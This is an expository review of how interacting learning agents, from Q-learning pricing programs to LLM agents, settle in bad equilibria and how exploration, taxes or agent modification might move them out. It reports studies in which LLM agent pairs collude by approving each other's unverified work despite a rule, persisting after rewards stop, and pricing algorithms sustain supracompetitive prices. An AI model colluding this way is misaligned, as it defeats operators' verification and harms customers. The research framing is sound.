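# How interacting AI systems get stuck in bad equilibria, and what gets them out

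## What a bad equilibrium is and why learning agents stay in one

Firms increasingly leave prices, trades and other decisions to software that learns from its results. When several such systems share a market or a task, each adapts to the others, and their joint behaviour often settles into a stable pattern. Such a pattern is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when no participant would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

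Many situations have several equilibria, and a population can settle in one that leaves everyone worse off than another would, or in one that benefits the participants but harms others. Both are bad equilibria, meaning stable patterns that are worse than another attainable one. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) see a serious risk that releasing powerful AI systems among people and programs that adapt to them could lead the whole system into a bad equilibrium. Network effects, dependence on infrastructure and habit may then make it difficult or impossible to leave.

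### A game with two equilibria

Two actions are enough to show the problem. Agents (here, any programs that choose actions and receive payoffs) meet in pairs, and each chooses A or B. Think of A as a new standard that works very well if the partner uses it too, and of B as an old one that works passably with anybody. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, use these payoffs:

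| Payoff to an agent that chooses | if the other chooses A | if the other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

If everyone chooses A, each agent gets 4, and an agent that switches alone drops to 3. If everyone chooses B, each gets 2, and an agent that switches alone drops to 0. So both patterns are equilibria. A game like this, in which each agent does best by matching the others, is called a coordination game.

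If a share x of the other agents choose A, then choosing A earns 4x on average and choosing B earns 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x. A is therefore the better reply only when 4x > 2 + x, which means x must be more than two thirds. In a group of ten, each agent faces nine others, so at least seven of them must already choose A. In the general formula Mohammadi and colleagues give, the threshold is what an agent loses by being the only one to leave B (here 2), divided by the sum of that loss and what it loses by being the only one to leave A (here 1).

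All-A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one with the highest payoff for everyone. But B is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better reply to an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, B yields 2.5 on average and A yields 2. An agent that is unsure what the others will do therefore has a good reason to choose B, and a population of such agents ends up with half the payoff it could have had.

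Moving from B to A also lowers the payoff of the agents that switch first. When a quarter of the population is at A, those agents average 1, while the agents still at B average 2.25, more than the 2 they got before anyone switched. The population's average payoff stays below 2 until a third of the agents have switched. Random mistakes can eventually move enough agents to A to pass the threshold, but until then each agent that switches earns less than it would at B.

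The two-thirds threshold applies to an agent that cares only about its average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues calculate that a moderately risk-averse agent would need about 88 per cent of the others at A, and a strongly risk-seeking one about 2 per cent. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a consistent result from a simulated version of the stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters choose between a stag that they can only catch together and a hare that each can catch alone. The most risk-averse learning agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60.

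### How the agents adapt

Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, its running estimate of the long-run reward that the action brings. Mostly it takes the action with the highest number. After each round it corrects the number for the action it has just taken, by a rule that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out:

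new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff received + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, below 1, sets how much future rewards count. Each update changes only the table's estimate for the action just taken, so an action the program has stopped taking keeps its old estimate, even if it is wrong. Designers therefore add exploration, which means the program occasionally picks an action at random.

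Suppose such a program is among agents that all choose B, with α at 0.1 and, for simplicity, δ at 0. Its estimates start at 1 for A and 2 for B. When it first tries A by chance, it receives 0, and its estimate for A falls to 0.9. After ten such tries, the estimate is about 0.35. Exploring has only confirmed that B is better, which is true as long as the others keep choosing B.

Agents built on large language models (LLMs) adapt differently. An LLM is a program trained to predict the next word of a text and then adjusted to follow instructions. In the usual experiment, its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed while it plays. Only the prompt changes, so the agent can adapt only through what it reads there. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten LLM agents play a repeated stag hunt. By default, each agent reads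 its own past choices and results, whether the last hunt succeeded, and how many agents chose hare, then answers "stag" or "hare". In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of four play five rounds and can see the full record. The next trial starts with a fresh prompt and an empty history, so nothing carries over.

Little is known about how an LLM turns such a record into its next choice. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that few studies examine whether these models have stable beliefs or how data changes those beliefs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) adds that the classical theories of learning in coordination games do not establish that LLM agents' beliefs change as those theories describe. We therefore can't assume that a theorem about learning agents holds for LLM agents without testing it on them.

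### What holds a bad pattern in place

Four things can keep learning agents in a bad equilibrium: the payoffs themselves, the threat of punishment, wrong beliefs about actions that no agent tries any more, and the agents' memory or trained habits. These causes can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies.

In the A/B game, the payoffs alone keep agents playing B, which would be each agent's best reply even if it knew the whole table. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds a trap of this kind for LLM agents. Each of two agents faces a decision with a hidden hazard that only the other agent can look up. An agent can do a small job for a sure reward, or give up some reward to check its partner's case and send a warning. If both check, each earns 0.55, and if neither does, each earns 0.35. If only one checks, it ends at −0.10 while its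 partner collects 0.50. By the threshold formula, checking has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to check as well.

The payoffs make this trap possible, but they don't determine which agents fall into it. When the price of a check rose from 0.10 to 0.15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 98.9 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 checked 5.6 per cent of the time. The trap is harder to escape when success requires unanimity. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten hunters each earn 20 if they all choose stag. If any of them chooses hare, those who chose stag earn 0. Choosing hare always earns 12. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the chance that all nine others choose it exceeds 60 per cent. If they choose independently, each must choose stag about 94 or 95 per cent of the time.

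Agents can punish each other only if they play repeatedly. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a month at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 that month, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 1 in every later month. If the sellers discount future earnings by a factor δ per month, keeping the high price is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total and cutting is worth 9 + δ/(1 − δ), so a seller does better to keep the high price when δ is above one half. In a single round, it would do better to cut. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated learned something similar by trial and error. They kept prices well above the competitive level, and a price cut led to a period of low prices followed by a gradual return to higher ones.

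High prices can persist without punishment, though, if the sellers' estimates are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes the general case. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. They may be false about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and because nobody makes it, the players see no evidence to the contrary. In a Q-learning program, an out-of-date number in the table has the same effect as a false belief.

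Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, isolated this force with programs that give future profit no weight and keep no record of past prices, which rules out punishment. Two sellers have a unit cost of 2 and can charge up to 10, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Competition should bring the price to 2.13 at most. When each program updated only its estimate for the price it had just charged, the median price over 100 simulations was 8.34. At that price each seller makes about 3.2. Either could take the whole market and make about 6.2 by cutting its price one step, but its table holds a lower profit estimate for that price, so it never tries it. When the programs also calculated what they would have earned at the prices they had not charged, every run ended at 2.13.

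Agents with memory can keep up a pattern of behaviour after the reason for it has gone. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of LLM agents approve or reject each other's work. A rule required more evidence than the agents' message channel could carry, so rejection was the only permitted verdict. But the reward usually favoured approval, and the agents drifted into approving. Cahyono then stopped the reward and told the agents it had stopped. With three different models, the pairs still approved each other's work in 56, 97 and 100 per cent of episodes. When their memory was wiped, they did so in none. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, where a temporary change leaves a system in a different state even after the original conditions return.

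A habit can also be stored in a model's weights, in which case clearing the history does not remove it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of an older OpenAI model to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling right, as American rules require, and another to pull left, as Indian rules require. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for copies without the extra training.

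### Bad for whom

In the A/B game, the bad equilibrium hurts the agents themselves. All of them would earn more at A, and if someone found a way to move the whole group there, each agent would do best to stay. High prices, by contrast, benefit the sellers. The two imaginary sellers would go from earning 5 a month to 1 if a regulator restored competition, and programs built to find profit may well return to high prices. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction in their classification of multi-agent failures. Miscoordination and conflict leave the agents with less than they could jointly have had. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers keeping prices up at their customers' expense.

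Who a bad equilibrium hurts can depend on whose objective we use to judge it. Cahyono's agents collected their reward by approving unverified work, which hurt the operator who had asked for verification. In Malenfant's game, the agents lose when neither checks, and in a real deployment anyone relying on their decisions would lose too.

Equilibria that harm the same people can persist for different reasons. Customers overpay in both Calvano and colleagues' simulations and Asker and colleagues' simulations. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, each seller is passing up an immediate gain, and better information is enough to bring the price down. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a seller that cuts its price is punished, so it has reason to keep the price high even if it understands its position perfectly.

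### Ways out, and the test for lock-in

Proposed remedies fall into three families. Mechanism redesign changes the rules or payoffs without changing the agents. In the A/B game, raising the payoff for choosing A against B from 0 to anything above 2 makes A the better reply whatever the others do, so all-B is no longer an equilibrium.

Another family of methods adds randomness, for instance by making agents explore more. This can correct a wrong estimate, as long as the agents try the neglected action often enough and at a time when it is rewarded. If the estimate is already correct, randomness can help only if enough agents try A at the same time to change the best reply.

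The remaining fixes retrain, reset or replace the agents, and the number of agents changed also matters here. If one agent in a group of ten is retrained to choose A, it will earn 0 a round until it learns to choose B again, but if eight are retrained together, A becomes the best reply for all ten. Wiping memories worked on Cahyono's pairs because fresh agents in that setting start out following the rule. Fresh agents in the A/B game would face the same payoffs as the old ones and might well settle on B again.

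A population needs help leaving a bad equilibrium only if it is stuck there. Lock-in means that the population stays in the equilibrium, or returns to it, after small shocks, after a change to a single agent, or after the removal of whatever first caused it. Researchers who claim lock-in should show that the same agents could reach another state under the same conditions, and say by what measure and for whom that state is better. They should also disturb the pattern and check whether it persists or returns.

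Many studies do not test whether a pattern returns after a disturbance. In the study by Asker and colleagues, the sellers stopped changing their prices, which shows that the pattern is stable when left alone, but nobody forced a price cut to see whether the high price would return. Calvano and colleagues did look at what follows a cut. Even a disturbance proves little without a baseline. Cahyono also tried two market games, one with a pair of competing sellers and one an auction, but neither gave a usable test because fresh agents in those games had no competitive default. A high price that outlasted the intervention therefore could not count as evidence that the agents' history was keeping the price high.

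## Theory: how random mistakes move a population between equilibria

Random mistakes can carry a population past the threshold between two equilibria, in either direction. In the early 1990s, game theorists began to ask where a population ends up if the mistakes never stop. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) defined a kind of long-run stability for systems under constant random shocks. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, applied the idea to coordination games and found that rare mistakes favour one equilibrium over all others in the long run, which in the A/B game is the worse one.

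### The model

In Mohammadi and colleagues' version, agents play the A/B game against random opponents from their own group. At each step, one randomly chosen agent can revise its action, while the others keep theirs. The agent uses the share of the group now choosing A, itself included, as the probability that its next opponent will choose A. It then chooses the best reply with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε.

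The state of such a group is the number of agents who choose A. Without mistakes, that number falls to zero or rises to the whole group and stays there, depending on where it started. With mistakes, however rare, the group can eventually get from any state to any other. As Bergin and Lipman (1996) explain in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, the share of time the group spends in each state therefore approaches a fixed value, whatever the starting point. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

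To find the stable equilibrium, we count mistakes. Suppose ten agents are all at B, and A is the better reply only when at least two thirds of the agents are at A. Seven agents must switch to A by mistake before the other three will follow by choosing their best reply. The resistance of a move between two equilibria is the smallest number of mistakes that can bring it about, so the resistance from B to A is 7. The resistance from A to B is 4, because four mistakes leave six agents at A, too few to make A the better reply.

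When ε is small, a run of seven mistakes has a probability of roughly ε⁷, and a run of four has a probability of roughly ε⁴. As ε shrinks, the first probability becomes negligible compared with the second. The group is therefore far more likely to leave A than to leave B, and only all-B is stochastically stable.

### How long the group waits

If the error rate is 5 per cent, or one revision in 20, a crude estimate of the wait is 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, revisions to leave all-B and 20⁴, or 160,000, to leave all-A. Both figures are too high because they leave out the many different sets of agents that could make the mistakes. Solving the model exactly gives about 19 million revisions to leave all-B and 3,100 to leave all-A. In the long run, A is the better reply at only about one revision in 7,000.

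The resistances grow in proportion to the size of the group, so the waits grow exponentially:

| Agents | Mistakes to leave all-B | Mistakes to leave all-A | Expected revisions to leave all-B | Expected revisions to leave all-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 19 million | 3,100 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 | 90 trillion | 110,000 |
| 100 | 67 | 34 | 4 × 10⁶¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million revisions a second, a hundred agents at all-A would stay there for nearly a million years, even though B wins in the long run in theory. The long-run prediction therefore has almost no practical meaning for a group of that size. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone. A large population that starts in an equilibrium stays there, whether that equilibrium is good or bad.

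Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, raise a related difficulty for engineers, whose systems have limited lifetimes. A learning rule's stochastically stable states don't show how long agents will be stuck on the way there. The paper compares two rules that have exactly the same stochastically stable states. Under the first, an agent considers all its actions, and under the second it compares its current action with a single random alternative. When both rules trap the agents in the same set of states, agents using the second rule, who have less information, tend to get out sooner.

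More noise shortens the wait in the bad equilibrium, but if the noise is permanent, the group soon returns there. If ten agents err 20 per cent of the time, they leave all-B after about 2,800 revisions on average, which might be acceptable, but they then leave all-A after about 58. While they are at all-A, their errors cut the average payoff from 4 to a little over 3. A temporary burst of exploration might avoid the return to all-B if it ended once the group had reached all-A.

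### Small neighbourhoods

The waits in the table are for populations in which every agent responds to the whole group. Ellison showed that waits can be much shorter when agents deal only with a few neighbours.

In a ring of a hundred agents, each plays only with the two beside it. If all choose A and then one chooses B by mistake, each of its neighbours has one neighbour at A and one at B. An agent prefers A only if at least two thirds of its neighbours choose A, so both now prefer B. About two times in three, one of them switches before the first agent corrects its mistake. The two adjacent agents at B then have no reason to go back, and the stretch of Bs grows at both ends until it covers the ring. A single mistake can therefore move the whole ring to B, which would take 34 mistakes in a fully mixed group. This doesn't take longer to begin in a larger ring, because there are more places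 where a stretch of Bs can start.

Unfortunately, this fast route leads to B. A stretch of As in a ring of Bs shrinks, because the agents at its ends have one neighbour playing A and one playing B, and so prefer B. An agent switches to A by choice only when both its neighbours already play A. Moving the whole ring from B to A therefore takes 50 mistakes, one at every other position, which is fewer than 67 but still far too many to be likely.

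Small neighbourhoods speed up the move to the risk-dominant action, but whether that helps depends on the payoffs. If A's payoff against B rose from 0 to 1.5, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one third. A would then spread round the ring from a single mistake, while a fully mixed group of a hundred would still need 34 mistakes to leave B. So a change in payoffs too small to eliminate the bad equilibrium might still move the population out of it quickly in one network and have no visible effect in another.

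Which equilibria are stochastically stable also depends on the shape of the network. In a star network, every other agent interacts only with one central agent. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) cites a result by Jackson and Watts that both equilibria are stochastically stable in a star. In the A/B game, one mistake by the central agent can be enough to move the population from either equilibrium to the other. If the central agent switches to A and doesn't revise for a while, A becomes the best reply for everyone else. Once more than two thirds of them have switched, the central agent has good reason to keep playing A.

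### Which mistakes agents make

So far every mistake has been equally likely. Bergin and Lipman objected that the results depend mostly on this assumption. If mistakes are experiments, agents that already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to make them, while agents in the poorer equilibrium might experiment in the hope of finding something better. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

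Bergin and Lipman's example is a game in which everyone earns 8 at the better equilibrium and 6 at the worse, risk-dominant one. Equal error rates select the worse one. They then set the error rate to ε in states where the worse action is the best reply and to ε to the power α in states where the better action is. In a large population, any α above 1.5 reverses the result. More generally, they prove that for any long-run pattern the population could have without mistakes, there are small error rates, varying from state to state, that produce almost exactly that pattern.

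In the A/B game with ten agents, the reversal requires α to be above 1.75, because four of the rarer mistakes must be less likely than seven of the more common ones. Suppose agents err 5 per cent of the time when B is the better reply and 0.25 per cent of the time when A is. The wait to leave all-B is still about 19 million revisions, but the wait to leave all-A rises from 3,100 to about 310 million, so the group spends about 94 per cent of its time near all-A. Agents that experiment less when they are doing well can make noise favour the good equilibrium, but in this example a group that starts at all-B must wait as long as before to leave it.

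Strictly, Bergin and Lipman's result holds only if the two error rates shrink toward zero at different speeds. If errors near all-A were always a tenth as common as errors near all-B, the population would still settle on B in the limit. But real agents have a fixed error rate, and at a fixed rate a constant difference between states can matter a great deal. Predicting which equilibrium noise will move a population toward therefore requires evidence about when its agents err, which the theory cannot provide.

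One common proposal is that mistakes become rarer as they cost more. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−k × (payoff from A − payoff from B)))

where a larger k means fewer mistakes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, explain how this changes the count. When every mistake is equally likely, each adds 1 to the resistance of a path. Under the logit rule, each adds the payoff that the agent gives up by making it.

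This makes matters worse in the A/B game, because mistakes that depend on the payoff lost favour B even more strongly than mistakes that don't. The first agent to leave all-B gives up 2, the next gives up 1.7, and the losses for all seven mistakes add up to 7.7. The first agent to leave all-A gives up only 1, and the losses for the four mistakes on that path add up to 2.2. Guo notes that under this rule the risk-dominant action wins in the long run on any network.

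*Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* shows that logit mistakes can also move a population quickly to the selected equilibrium, even if it is fully mixed rather than divided into small neighbourhoods, provided the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. In the A/B game, for example, if k is set so that an agent at all-B errs 5 per cent of the time, the same agent errs almost 19 per cent of the time at all-A, where a mistake loses half as much payoff. That is too often for A to last in a large population. Each mistake lowers the share at A, which reduces the payoff lost from the next mistake and so makes it more likely. After about seven revisions per agent, nine tenths of the population is at B, and the same noise has practically no chance of returning it to A.

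The same speed helps a population when the better option is also risk-dominant. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) shows that if an innovation's payoff is at least 150 per cent higher than the status quo's, and agents follow the logit rule with an error rate of at least 5 per cent, the innovation spreads widely in any network in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper limit on the wait that holds for any network, which is useful because the links in a real network are often unknown or changing. A higher payoff is enough to make an option risk-dominant when agents that fail to match get nothing, but not in the A/B game, because an agent at B still gets 3 from a partner at A.

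Agents may also follow a rule other than best reply. Guo describes a result by Robson and Vega-Redondo for agents that meet at random and copy whatever earned the most. In their model, the payoff-dominant equilibrium survives. Suppose two agents in an all-B population switch to A by mistake and happen to meet. They earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, so the others copy them. Two mistakes can be enough in a population of any size. However, the agents need to see each other's payoffs, and they have to judge an action by how well it just did for someone else rather than how well it would do for them.

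Mistakes can also be deliberate experiments. Hwang and Rey-Bellet study agents that experiment with an action only if they would benefit from everyone adopting it. In a bargaining game, this leads to a more equal division than ordinary logit mistakes do, because the side that would lose from a change no longer helps cause it by accident. In the A/B game, such agents would experiment at all-B but never at all-A. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also find that when there are several alternatives to the status quo, a large population is most likely to leave it through repeated mistakes towards the same alternative. Experiments spread across the alternatives do less to dislodge the status quo.

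All these agents can compare actions, at least roughly, but many learning programs have only the rewards they receive to learn from. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) extends the theory to one such kind of program. After each round, the program becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, in proportion to the reward, and it occasionally picks an action at random. If all payoffs are positive, the long-run states are those in which every agent keeps to a single action. Chasparis gives a method for finding which of these states are stochastically stable. The result does not necessarily apply to Q-learning, which updates differently.

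### Mixed populations and partial repairs

An agent's attitude to risk affects its threshold, and therefore the long-run outcome. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, show that if all agents share the same attitude, making them more risk-seeking shifts the long-run outcome towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whether mistakes are equally likely or logit. With equally likely mistakes, A is the long-run outcome in a large population once its threshold falls below one half, because leaving B then takes fewer mistakes than leaving A.

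A population whose agents differ in their attitude to risk can settle into a split that earns less on average than if all chose A or all chose B. In an example by Mohammadi and colleagues, 30 of 100 agents are strongly risk-seeking and 70 are moderately risk-averse. The risk-seeking agents choose A if at least 3 of the 100 agents do, while the risk-averse agents need at least 88. If the 30 choose A and the 70 choose B, no agent wants to switch. The agents at A earn 1.2 on average and those at B earn 2.3, so the group average is 1.97, compared with 2 at all-B and 4 at all-A. Every agent would prefer all-A, even given its own attitude to risk.

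The split also takes far fewer mistakes to enter than to leave. From all-B, 3 mistakes are enough to make the risk-seeking agents switch to A, which takes about 75 revisions at a 5 per cent error rate. From all-A, 13 mistakes are enough to make the risk-averse agents switch to B. Leaving the split takes 28 mistakes towards all-B or 58 towards all-A. With three equilibria, the long-run winner is the one that the group can reach from both of the others with the fewest mistakes in total, including by routes through a third equilibrium. The totals are 16 for the split, 41 for all-B and 61 for all-A. Random mistakes would therefore soon move this population from one bad equilibrium to a slightly worse one.

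Mohammadi and colleagues propose changing some of the agents while leaving the payoffs alone. They start with 100 risk-neutral agents, which choose A only if at least 67 of the group do, and make some of them strongly risk-seeking. The planner must change at least 34 agents to make all-A the only stochastically stable equilibrium.

The planner has to modify at least 34 agents because the unmodified agents move to A only when 67 agents are already there. Once 34 modified agents are at A, it takes 33 more mistakes to reach that threshold. It takes 34 mistakes to bring the group down from all-A to the point where the unmodified agents leave, so all-A is selected by a margin of one mistake. With 33 modified agents, the move takes 34 mistakes in either direction, and all-A is no longer the only equilibrium selected. Making those 33 more willing to take risks doesn't help, because they are already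 at A and the others' threshold doesn't change.

The change to each agent must also be large enough, and modifying more agents can't make up for a change that is too small. If the modified agents still want more than half the group at A before they join, B remains easier to reach than A even when the planner has modified everyone. In a large population, the modified agents' threshold must be below one half. If the planner modifies no more than two thirds of the agents, their threshold must be below one third. Otherwise, starting the move out of all-B takes at least as many mistakes as undoing all-A.

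Modifying only some of the agents can lower the average payoff. If the modified agents are strongly risk-seeking and make up less than about 4 per cent of a large population, all-B remains the long-run outcome. Between 4 per cent and one third, the population settles into a split in which the average payoff is below the initial 2. The average is lowest, at about 1.92, when the share is one sixth. A planner who raised the share gradually and watched the average payoff could easily conclude that the method did not work and stop too soon.

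The planner could instead add new risk-seeking agents without modifying the existing ones. For a group of 100, this takes at least 51 new agents, compared with 34 modifications, because each new agent also enlarges the group and so raises the number of risk-seeking agents needed to reach the threshold.

These are long-run results, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't estimate how long the change would take. With 34 modified agents and a 5 per cent error rate, the expected wait to get from the split to A's territory is about 10²⁶ revisions. Modifying 67 agents shortens the wait enormously, because three mistakes are then enough to start the modified agents moving, and if all 67 reach A, the other 33 have reason to follow. The modified agents resemble a committed minority, which keeps to one convention whatever the others do, but they are a majority and would go back to B if almost nobody else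 were at A. The planner would have to add 201 agents to get the same effect with newcomers alone.

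## Theory: how exploration decides where learning agents settle

A designer who controls how much the agents explore can raise exploration for a while, give the agents time to change their behavior, and then lower exploration again, instead of waiting for rare mistakes. To work out where the agents then settle, theorists mostly study smooth Q-learning, in which one number sets the strength of exploration.

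### The equation and its resting points

A smooth Q-learning program chooses by the logit rule, applied to its own estimates instead of the actual payoffs, with k written as 1/T, where T is the temperature. It has no separate rule for random trials. When T is close to zero, the program almost always takes the action with the higher estimate, and when T is very large, it picks each action with nearly equal probability. An LLM's temperature setting uses the same formula, but it randomises the choice of the next word and has no direct connection with payoffs.

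Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show how to get from this rule to an equation of motion. They let an agent sample its actions for a short interval, move each estimate part of the way towards the average payoff of that action, and shrink the interval to zero. For a large population with a share x at A, and with time suitably rescaled, the result is

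dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [payoff from A − payoff from B − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the share at A changes. The payoff difference pulls the population towards whichever action currently has the higher payoff. The term with T pulls it towards an even split, because ln(x/(1 − x)) is zero at one half, positive above it and negative below it. This pull grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1, so neither action ever dies out while T is above zero. The factor x(1 − x) affects how fast the share changes, but not in which direction.

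Without the T term, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) traces the link between the two fields to Börgers and Sarin, and extends the analysis to games in which the players' actions change their environment.

The equation describes average behaviour, so a population that follows it moves in a definite direction and can't cross a threshold through a run of random mistakes. It can cross only if the payoffs or the temperature change.

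The population rests where the two pulls cancel. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium: the agents respond to the payoffs with as much randomness as T allows, and their behaviour produces those same payoffs. In the A/B game, the payoff difference is 3x − 2, so the resting points are the solutions of

3x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x))

Kianercy and Galstyan count the solutions by plotting both sides of the equation. The left side is a straight line, and the right side is a curve that plunges near 0 and shoots up near 1. If T is small, the curve is almost flat in between, so the line can cross it three times. Raising T makes the curve steeper, and above a critical temperature, here about 0.32, the line crosses it only once.

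| Temperature | Stable share at A, near all-B | Tipping point | Stable share at A, near all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 81% | 94% |
| 0.33 | 0.24% | none | none |
| 1 | 20% | none | none |
| 5 | 47% | none | none |

Suppose the population is near all-A at a temperature of 0.2, and someone raises the temperature to 0.33. As the temperature increases, the upper resting point falls and the tipping point rises until they meet at about 88 per cent and vanish. This abrupt change in the number of resting points is called a bifurcation. The population then slides all the way to B. When the temperature returns to 0.2, the upper resting point reappears, but the population is far below the tipping point and stays at B. This dependence on past temperatures is called hysteresis.

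In this game, temporary exploration can move a population out of the good equilibrium, all-A, but can't move it there from all-B. However high the temperature, no more than half the agents choose A, and the tipping point is never below two thirds, so a population that starts at all-B returns to it as the temperature falls.

### An example where it works

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives a game in which a temporary rise in temperature does help. Two players each choose between two actions, here called Red and Blue. If both choose Red, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose Blue, player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 4. If their choices differ, neither earns anything. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but Red has the higher total payoff, at 12 against 9 for Blue.

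Each player follows its own smooth Q-learning equation, with a temperature of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. The pair has settled near Blue. Player 1 chooses Red with probability 0.05 and player 2 with probability 0.14.

If player 1's temperature rises while player 2's stays the same, the resting point near Blue disappears at about 1.5. By 5, the only resting point left has player 1 choosing Red about 57 per cent of the time and player 2 choosing it about 43 per cent of the time. When player 1's temperature then falls back to 1, the pair doesn't return to Blue, and player 1 ends up choosing Red with probability 0.997.

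It works because player 1 prefers Red as soon as player 2 chooses it more than a third of the time. When player 1 is choosing almost at random, player 2 leans towards Blue, but at a temperature of 2 it still picks Red about 38 per cent of the time. This is just enough to make player 1 favour Red, and player 2 then shifts to Red as well.

If player 2's temperature had been 1, the figure would have been 27 per cent, and the pair would have gone back to Blue. The outcome changes at about 1.44 in this game, a threshold Yang and colleagues call the inverting temperature.

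At the end of the example, player 2 still chooses Blue about 27 per cent of the time because its temperature is still 2. To collect nearly all of the 12, the designer also has to cool player 2, but only after cooling player 1. If the designer cooled player 2 while player 1 was still at temperature 5, player 2 would settle on Blue and player 1 would return to Blue too.

Exploration also temporarily lowers the players' combined payoff. Under the payoffs above, it averages about 7.5 at the start, 5.1 at the peak of exploration and 8.7 once player 1's temperature is back to 1. Moving from the Blue equilibrium to the Red one raises player 1's payoff from 5 to 10 but permanently cuts player 2's from 4 to 2, so Blue is the bad equilibrium only if we judge by the total.

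### A temporary tax as a rise in temperature

A regulator usually can't reset the exploration rate in somebody else's software, but it may be able to tax what the software earns. The logit rule divides the difference in payoffs by T, so cutting every payoff to a fifth has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying T by five. Yang and colleagues use this to restate their example as a tax. An 80 per cent tax on player 1's earnings raises its effective temperature from 1 to 5, and abolishing the tax lowers it to 1 again. Because the tax takes the same share of whatever the player earns, it shrinks the payoff difference between Red and Blue without favouring either.

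The idea comes from Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*. They looked for ways to impose taxes gradually and then remove them so that both players end up better off. In one game, they found paths on which every small change in the tax rates raises both players' expected payoffs. In another, one player loses before gaining, and Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player through a bond that both players repay at the end. In their comparisons, results were always worse when each player adjusted its own tax rate independently than when a regulator chose the rates or the players bargained over them.

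The tax works only on agents that already explore a little. A perfect maximiser would make the same choice with or without it, since a fifth of 10 is still more than a fifth of 5. The less the agents explore, the heavier the tax must be. In the example, any rate above about 34 per cent would eliminate the resting point near Blue. If player 1's own temperature had been 0.1 instead of 1, the rate would have had to exceed 93 per cent. No flat tax would affect a program that rescales its rewards to a standard range before learning from them.

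*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a whole population stuck with a wasteful technology. Each technology's payoff is proportional to the share of agents using it, and the old one carries an extra cost. The paper proves that raising the temperature above a critical value and then returning it to zero moves everyone to the new technology, whatever the starting point. In the paper's example, the share using the old technology falls gradually to 69 per cent as the temperature rises, then drops to 15 per cent after one more tiny increase. The remaining users switch as the temperature falls.

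This would appeal to a planner who can't afford a permanent subsidy or isn't allowed to favour one technology. The result also holds under bounded disturbances to the learning process and network effects of any strength. But Leonardos and colleagues assume that the new technology is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, which is a large advantage because even agents that choose almost at random lean towards it. The researchers also leave laboratory and field tests to future work.

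### When exploration makes things worse

In the A/B game, agents that choose almost at random lean towards the worse action. Yang and colleagues' theorem on temporary changes in temperature excludes games of this kind, where both players would lose more by deviating from one equilibrium on their own than from the other, but the other has the higher total payoff.

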